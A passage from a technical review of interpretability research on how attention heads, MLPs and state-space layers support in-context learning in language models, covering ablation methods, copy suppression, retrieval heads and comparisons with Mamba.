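| Threshold, 1B | 57.6 | 41.6 (−0.56) | 60.0 (+0.16) | 45.6 (−0.43) |
| Threshold, 1.4B | 60.8 | 53.6 (−0.32) | 65.4 (+0.15) | 60.4 (−0.13) |
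| Divisibility, 410M | 55.6 | 54.8 (−0.39) | 59.0 (+0.16) | 64.0 (−0.14) |
| Divisibility, 1B | 54.6 | 31.2 (−0.99) | 58.2 (+0.21) | 38.6 (−0.78) |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | 56.2 | 55.6 (−0.49) | 59.8 (+0.13) | 50.4 (−0.38) |

Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in every case. In the first row, the two groups cancel each other so completely that an experimenter who removed all 14 heads together and looked only at $R$ would conclude that the heads did nothing.

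Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, doesn't solve the problem. On the threshold task, the 20 heads with the largest effects in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility task, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers. The ranking by Bansal and colleagues has the same weakness.

The study also shows that attention is a poor predictor of what a head does. Cancellers attend less than writers to the labels in the demonstrations and more to the commas and spaces between items. Yet for 20 of the 27 cancellers, the numbers and labels contributed more to the output than the punctuation and the start of the text. In the smallest model's strongest canceller, almost all the suppression came from the demonstration labels. When Wang kept this head's attention weights fixed but shuffled the value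 vectors between positions, its suppression fell by 82% on the threshold task and 52% on the divisibility task.

Some heads lower the right answer's logit on one task and raise it on another. In the 410-million-parameter model, Wang also removed the threshold task's cancellers while the model was naming antonyms. The right answer's logit fell by 1.56, so the group had been raising it. On capitals, the same group still lowered it. The term "canceller" therefore describes what a head does on a particular task.

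The accuracy gains are weak evidence that these heads harm few-shot learning in general. Both tasks are synthetic, and the intact models are only 55% to 61% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. If the number pairs and rules are drawn evenly and the labels keep their meaning, a model that ignored the prompt and always gave the more common label would score about 61% on the threshold task and 71% on the divisibility task. Unless the prompts were balanced, part of the gain could come from a shift towards that label. The assignment of roles is less affected by this problem, because it depends on how a head's output changes with the demonstrated rule. Wang also selected the heads differently from Todd and colleagues, so it isn't clear how many of them would qualify as function vector heads under the standard method.

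### Zeros and averages

The result of an experiment can depend on how the experimenter removes a head. When Wang zeroed the writers in the one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the divisibility task fell from 54.6% to 31.2%. When each writer's output was replaced with its average on that task, accuracy rose to 63.4%. The effects were smaller in the other two models, but zeroing the writers still lowered accuracy on this task slightly, and averaging their outputs still raised it.

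Only zeroing removes what a head adds to every prompt of the task. If part of this constant output balances the two labels, removing it can push the model towards one of them. An accuracy of 31.2% fits this explanation, because it is far below chance and close to the 29% that, under the assumptions above, a model would score by always giving the rarer label.

With both methods, though, average $R$ fell whenever the writers were removed and rose whenever the cancellers were. Accuracy can move in the opposite direction from $R$ because it depends only on whether each answer is right, not on how confident the model is. It rises if a small shift corrects a wrong answer, even if the model becomes much less confident in answers that stay right. Removing both groups from the smallest model lowered average $R$ on the divisibility task by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points.

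Zeroing also causes more of the rescaling described above. Rushing and Nanda tested a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, where only the final normalisation can respond to the head's removal. Zeroing this head could *raise* the logit of the right token even when the head had been supporting that token. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation fixed. A result is less likely to be an artefact of the ablation method if it holds under both zero and mean ablation, as Yin and Steinhardt report for theirs.

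### Why a model might have such heads

Training can produce heads that lower the probability of right answers. The best-understood case is L10H7, the strongest anti-induction head in GPT-2 Small. According to *Copy Suppression*, this behavior seems harmful on a narrow task but is a useful correction in ordinary text.

Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", because recent words often recur. Head L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's query vector depends on what the model is about to predict, so the head attends to the earlier word that the model is about to repeat.

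The weights support this account. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything it does except suppress earlier tokens that the model was already predicting. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. They also found that GPT-2 was slightly overconfident with the head's direct contribution and slightly underconfident without it. They don't claim to know whether this is why such heads form.

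Copy suppression also explains some self-repair. When a text mentions John and Mary and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 predicts "John", mainly because three heads copy that name. L10H7 and a similar head partly suppress this prediction. When the researchers removed the three copying heads, the model predicted the name less strongly, so there was less to suppress. The reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which start to copy the name when the usual heads don't.

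Wang's cancellers may also be suppressing copying. If the right label has already appeared in the demonstrations, a head that suppresses confident repetition would work against that label. The order of the heads is consistent with this, since 23 of the 27 cancellers come after at least one writer. With antonyms, the answer is usually absent from the prompt, so a copy suppressor would have little effect. But this wouldn't explain why the threshold task's cancellers actively support antonyms, so copy suppression is at most part of the explanation.

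### One head with several jobs, one job shared by several heads

All these experiments assume that a head is a sensible unit to study. That assumption fails for a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Luger and colleagues found does three jobs that have little in common. Earlier work had found that it helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad range of text, it also attends from the second part of a long word to the first, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. The head's query vectors, key vectors and outputs form separate clusters for each job. Removing the head would disrupt all three jobs, so someone studying only one of them would misjudge the head's role.

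Another head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think it may do one general job, finding the content that the model is about to repeat, but they can't yet state this precisely enough to test it.

The name "function vector head" could be misleading in either way, since it comes from prompts that all have much the same form.

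Different heads can also do different parts of the same job. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) examines a two-layer transformer without MLPs, with two induction heads. One mattered more for code, and removing it most hurt the model's performance on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The other mattered more for patterns in ordinary prose. Averaging over both kinds of text would make the two heads look interchangeable, and removing one of them would reveal only part of what induction contributes.

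### Splitting attention into features

If one head can do several jobs, researchers need a smaller unit. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, break down the attention score itself. They first train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate the residual stream as a sum of a few "features". Each feature is a fixed direction $u_a$ that ideally stands for something recognisable, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle", and has a strength $f_a$ at each position. Apart from scaling and small correction terms, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

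$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\;\, u_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_b$$

Listing the largest terms in a head's attention score shows why the head attends where it does. Kamath and colleagues used the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that retrieve "Sally" scored a position mainly on whether it holds a name and whether that name belongs to an aunt or uncle. These criteria are looser than the one the standard account would suggest, which is whether the position came right after the previous "Aunt".

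To test this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key vectors at "Sally" in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts. The feature still depends on information carried forward from the first "Aunt", so the circuit has the same two steps as literal induction, except that it passes on a meaning instead of a token.

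One head can also combine literal and looser matching. If a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", part of the score comes from matching "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and part comes from matching two aunt-or-uncle features. Suppose the first match adds 3 to the score and the second adds 2. A test on random tokens would detect only the 3, because there would be no aunt-or-uncle features to match.

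Luger and colleagues found the same division in a head that helps with rhyme. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query vector represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key vector represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The output was a plain copy of the line break, so only the QK circuit was unusual. This is good evidence for Olsson and colleagues' idea that induction heads can match by similarity and then copy as usual.

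This method doesn't remove the earlier difficulties. It explains the scores at each position but not how positions compete in the softmax, and the features only approximate the residual stream. The examples come from a few prompts. Kamath and colleagues had to alter many heads to change the answer, and suspect that later heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many. This counts against Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads aren't repaired, at least when the text contains more to match on than the tokens themselves.

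### Different heads at different moments

Most lists of important heads are based on averages over many prompts. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same heads are active at every step of an answer. They hid a short passage in a long document and had five models reproduce the passage. At each step, they counted a head as a retrieval head if it attended most to a token in the passage and the model then produced that token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads qualified at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads qualified at least once.

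The researchers compared these heads with a fixed list of the 20 that retrieve most often on average. The Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads. They conclude that the active heads don't simply rotate within a somewhat larger pool.

Their figures suggest otherwise. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the index can't exceed about 0.13 even if every active head is on the list, so a value of 0.12 means nearly all of them are on it. By the same arithmetic, an index of 0.35 means eight or nine of the 13 are among the top 20. A fixed list of 100 heads, a tenth of the model's heads, seems to capture most of those that retrieve at a typical step, though it doesn't indicate which will be active for a given token.

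Lin and colleagues found that removing the heads that were active at each step did far more damage than removing a similar number of heads that were important on average. This comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers first ran the model to find which heads attended to the right token, then removed exactly those and ran the step again. Still, it shows that other heads could not fully replace them. As the researchers removed more of the active heads, others began to retrieve, including some of the 20 most important on average, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero once they had removed 20.

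## How much of in-context learning happens outside attention heads?

Most of the studies described so far looked for the source of in-context learning only among attention heads. Todd and colleagues did so because only heads move information between token positions. That is a good reason to expect heads to carry information about the task to the end of the prompt, but it doesn't show where the model works out the answer.

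The usual patching score can't separate these two jobs, because the rise it measures in the right answer's probability includes whatever later MLPs do with a head's output. A head that only passed "name the capital" to an MLP that stored all the capitals would still get the full score. Ranking only heads will also always place some of them at the top, even if most of the computation happens elsewhere.

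### Removing MLPs

When Bansal and colleagues pruned OPT-66B, accuracy fell much sooner as they removed MLPs than as they removed heads. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, made a more direct comparison in eight models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The task was to continue a repeated artificial sequence. The study zeroed the head with the highest induction score and, in a separate run, the whole MLP in the same layer. It also zeroed 24 random heads, one at a time, for comparison. Higher numbers in the first two columns mean more damage to copying:

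| Model | Top induction head removed | MLP removed | Head's effect relative to random heads (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

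Removing the MLP did more damage than removing the induction head in five of the eight models. The induction head mattered more in the other three, which are the only models where its effect clearly stood out from those of random heads. The largest MLP effect, in Pythia-70M, is hard to interpret because the induction head's effect there was within the normal range for random heads. Removing any component may impair copying in such a small model.

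Saldaña Ulloa also ran no controls for the MLPs, such as removing MLPs from other layers or checking whether the model lost unrelated abilities too. An MLP in these models has about twice as many weights as all the heads in its layer together, so in Pythia-70M, with eight heads per layer, it is about 16 times as large as one head. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits contribute to in-context copying, which is about as much as the data support. The paper does not conclude that attention matters more than MLPs.

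### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

A better test of whether an ablation is specific is to apply the same damage to two nearly identical tasks. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) did this with questions about the colours of objects. Each prompt listed some objects and contained one demonstration, and the two versions differed only in the first letter of the demonstration's answer. If the answer was "Silver", the task was abstractive, because the model had to reply "Brown" although the prompt contained only "brown". If it was "silver", the task was extractive, because the model could copy "brown" from the prompt.

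The researchers then removed MLPs, starting from the last layer. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, removing 24 MLPs lowered accuracy by 17% on the extractive version and by 73%, to 1%, on the abstractive one. The other models showed the same pattern for both colours and capitals. Without these MLPs, the model could still process the question and find the right colour, so general damage doesn't explain the drop on the abstractive version. Late MLPs seem to matter specifically for producing an answer that isn't in the prompt.

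To find out when this happens, Merullo and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, which gives the model's provisional answer. They gave GPT-2 Medium one demonstration and then asked it for the capital of Poland. Its provisional answer was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards, and the MLP in layer 19 made the change. When the prompt already stated that Warsaw was the capital, "Warsaw" appeared at layer 16, without "Poland" appearing first.

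They saved the vector that this MLP had added and used it to replace the output of the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 on new prompts. One new prompt repeated the words "table mug free China", which don't suggest capitals. Across many countries, the right capital rose from about the tenth most likely token to about the third, and it came first 21.3% of the time. Similar vectors put the right answer first 53.5% of the time for capitalising a word and 7.8% of the time for forming the past tense.

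A fixed vector can't look up each country's capital separately. It works only to the extent that the step from a country to its capital is the same for every country, so that

$$\text{Warsaw} - \text{Poland} \approx \text{Beijing} - \text{China}$$

Merullo and colleagues found no such mechanism for relations that aren't one-to-one, such as a country and its language. A fixed step can't explain antonyms either, because each word in a pair is the antonym of the other. In GPT-J, the vectors worked well for capitalising words but less well for naming capital cities and forming the past tense. So the fixed step is one method MLPs use, and other tasks must need a different one.

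MLPs can also combine the task and the query in a way that depends on both. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer in which the MLP receives the sum of a subject's vector $s$ and a relation's vector $r$. Each neuron multiplies this sum by its weights $w$ and squares the result:

$$\big(w \cdot (s + r)\big)^2 = (w \cdot s)^2 + (w \cdot r)^2 + 2\,(w \cdot s)(w \cdot r)$$

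The last term is large only if the neuron responds to both the subject and the relation, such as "Egypt" and "capital of". With enough such neurons, an MLP can store a separate answer for every pair. The theory assumes that the MLP stores facts this way, so it isn't evidence that language models do, although the paper reports that trained MLPs behaved similarly on its task. The theory does show how attention and the MLP could divide the work, where attention brings the subject and relation together and the MLP supplies the fact.

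### When the answer is already in the prompt

If late MLPs matter mainly when the prompt doesn't contain the answer, attention heads should account for most of in-context learning when it does. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced a task of this second kind through three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompt labels sentences with arbitrary words, such as "bar" for a complaint about cold soup and "foo" for a pleasant evening with friends, and the model has to label a new sentence.

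In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, to the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, about 90 later heads compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the matching labels. They are in effect induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. About two dozen other heads lower the logit of the most recent label, which corrects a bias towards repeating it. MLPs start to contribute in the late layers, where they help turn the result into logits.

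The researchers tested the storage step by changing one thing at a time. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the answer, and the value vectors at the label positions in nine upper layers accounted for 86% of this effect. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class reduced the log-probability advantage of the correct label by 2.87, and the key vectors in the same layers accounted for 2.35 of that. Using a different sentence of the same class changed the advantage by only 0.08.

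Gao and Gao report that the heads they identified can reproduce the behaviour by themselves. This supports an explanation by attention heads, but hardly by just a few of them, since the three groups make up more than a tenth of Qwen's 1,152 heads and none directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer's logit. The heads also pass on classes that the model has computed from the words of each sentence, and earlier MLPs may well contribute to that computation.

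### Task information that one vector doesn't capture

The function vector account also limits the search to the last token before the answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked at other positions too, mainly in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Their prompts marked each query with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". They took the residual stream at one of these formatting tokens and used it to overwrite the residual stream at the same token in a prompt without demonstrations.

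The vector from the colon just before the answer made the model do the task, while vectors from the other formatting tokens had almost no effect on most tasks. Yet once the prompt contained a full demonstration, a linear classifier could use the vector from any of these tokens to identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing. Differences in vocabulary between tasks could explain some of this accuracy, but the classifier remained accurate on tasks that shared their vocabulary. The model therefore has information about the task throughout the prompt, but mostly in a form that can't make it do the task until just before the answer. A classifier's success at some position is thus weak evidence that the model uses the task information there.

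More demonstrations, up to 32, gave better vectors on 12 of the 14 tasks. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models clearly improved at counting with more demonstrations, but the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. The vectors also fell short when the model had to do a different task on each of several words, because a vector from the colon specified only the first task. Information about the later tasks appeared at the commas before their answers, but patching those commas alone didn't fully restore those tasks. Function vectors built from heads gave results consistent with these.

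Li and colleagues mostly changed one token at one layer, and they note that wider interventions might recover more. Their results count against the idea that a few heads always deliver a complete description of the task at the end of the prompt. But heads could still be the explanation, since they might deliver the information piece by piece. For the counting tasks, nobody has yet identified which components keep track of the count.

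### Networks without attention

The transformer architecture limits each MLP to one position at a time, but MLPs in general don't have this limit. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained plain MLPs that receive all of a prompt's examples at once. Each prompt in the regression task had its own hidden weights, so a network could not succeed by memorising them. With enough training compute, plain MLPs came about as close to the lowest possible error as transformers did. So did MLP-Mixers, which alternate between MLPs that work across positions and MLPs that work within each one. The three also performed similarly at classifying points from eight labelled examples, and MLPs beat transformers on some puzzles about relations, such as finding the odd one out.

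Plain MLPs failed completely at regression with more than 26 examples, though Mixers didn't. All the tasks were artificial, so the study shows that in-context learning is possible without attention but provides little evidence about language.

Recurrent networks are closer competitors to transformers for language. They read one token at a time and store what they need in a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps key and value vectors for every earlier token. Among the modern kinds are state-space models such as Mamba. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, write the core of its successor, Mamba-2, as

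$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + x_t b_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t c_t$$

At each token, the model shrinks the old state $H_{t-1}$ by a factor $a_t$ and adds the new content $x_t$, stored under an address $b_t$. It then reads the state with a vector $c_t$. Working this out for the whole sequence gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (a_{s+1} \cdots a_t)\,(b_s \cdot c_t)\, x_s$$

This is a linear attention head with fading memory, in which $c_t$ acts as the query vector, $b_s$ as a key vector and $x_s$ as a value vector. So whether a model works "without attention" is partly a matter of degree. Because this head has no softmax to concentrate the weight on a single match, such a model would probably learn in context but have trouble finding one item among many.

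In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), state-space models, which have no attention heads, learned a range of tasks in context but struggled with decision trees and retrieval. Transformers struggled with sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones at a few hidden positions is odd or even. A hybrid of the two architectures did best overall.

### Induction by other means

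In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) examined how different architectures recall the value paired with a key. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the model should answer "3". They trained small models on prompts with 32 pairs, then changed the key in the prompt (here the first "C") so that the model could no longer find the answer. Between the first and second layers, they then restored the vector from the unchanged prompt at one position. In an ordinary induction circuit, the first layer copies "C" to the position of "3", so restoring the vector there should recover the correct answer. If restoring it at the last token recovers the answer instead, the first layer has completed the retrieval.

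| Architecture | Best probability of the right answer | Position that repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | the value, "3" |
| Based (linear attention and short convolutions) | 99% | the value, "3" |
| Mamba | 90% | usually the last token |
| DeltaNet | 85% | the last token |
| Hyena | 30% | the last token |
| H3 | 2% | none (fails at the task) |

Mamba can do the task in one layer because each layer begins with a short convolution, which blends every token with the three before it. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution or narrowed it to one token, Mamba failed at the task, but it succeeded when the convolution covered two tokens. The convolution supplies information about the previous token, as a previous-token head does in a transformer. The "smeared keys" of Olsson and colleagues did the same for one-layer transformers. On a harder task, where a key and its value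 need not be adjacent, Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer induction mechanism like a transformer's.

Researchers disagree about how much the convolution matters. According to Boesch and Wee, *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) recovered much of Mamba's recall without the convolution by tuning the learning rate. Boesch and Wee's own experiments, with models of about 29,000 parameters, partly support this. At the same learning rate, adding a convolution raised recall from 0.52 to 0.98 in a relative of DeltaNet and from 0.15 to 0.59 in a simplified Mamba-2. With a better learning rate, the DeltaNet relative reached 0.87 without a convolution, but the simplified Mamba-2 never got above 0.17.

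Training also affected recall over a distance. When distracting tokens separated four pairs from the query, a recurrent model scored 0.02, no better than chance. The same architecture reached 1.00 when Boesch and Wee trained it on short gaps first and gradually lengthened them. This training succeeded in seven of ten runs, compared with one in ten without it. Some of the difference in performance between recurrent models and transformers may therefore come from how researchers train them, at least at this tiny scale.

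### Pretrained models with and without attention

Larger state-space models trained on ordinary text also contain parts that resemble function vector heads. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) applied Todd and colleagues' patching test to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Adding the selected outputs to prompts without demonstrations helped Mamba do tasks such as naming capitals, much as it helped transformers. It helped Mamba-2 little, although ablating the selected heads hurt Mamba-2 about as much as it hurt other models.

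The comparison isn't quite even because Mamba has no separate heads. The researchers treated each layer's whole output as one head, while Mamba-2 divides each layer into many small heads. A task signal spread thinly over many heads would be harder to find. In all the architectures, the vectors helped less with tasks that require understanding a passage, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. Those tasks may depend on other mechanisms, but the study didn't test this.

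Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found similar retrieval circuits in transformers and state-space models. On multiple-choice questions, "gather" heads collect each option at its last token, and a later "aggregate" head retrieves the right one. They cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers, with only one head in each of the last two, and it still scored 66% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing either head reduced the score to about 25%, which is chance. The same heads matter less in the full model, where other heads that the pruning removed could compensate for their loss. When the full model had to look up an entry in a made-up dictionary of 20, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

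The state-space models spread their weight more broadly over neighbouring tokens and needed more heads for the same job. The pruned Llama kept 98% of its score with a single aggregate head, but a pruned Mamba model kept only 86% with four.

In-context learning therefore doesn't require attention in general. But this doesn't show which parts of a transformer produce it. Mamba moves information between positions with convolutions and a recurrent state, whereas a transformer can do so only with its attention heads. So the heads could be indispensable in a transformer even though other architectures can learn in context without them.

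Wang and colleagues tested two hybrid models, which contain both attention and state-space layers. Training appears to have favoured attention, since the useful function vector heads were mostly attention heads. Bick and colleagues disabled retrieval in nine attention heads of the hybrid Zamba2-7B and left its state-space layers intact. Its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its average on tests that depend mainly on knowledge stayed at about 70%. They also built a state-space copy of Llama-3.1-8B by training each layer to imitate the original. The copy scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for Llama. Restoring two of Llama's attention heads, both in the same layer, raised the copy's score to 50%.
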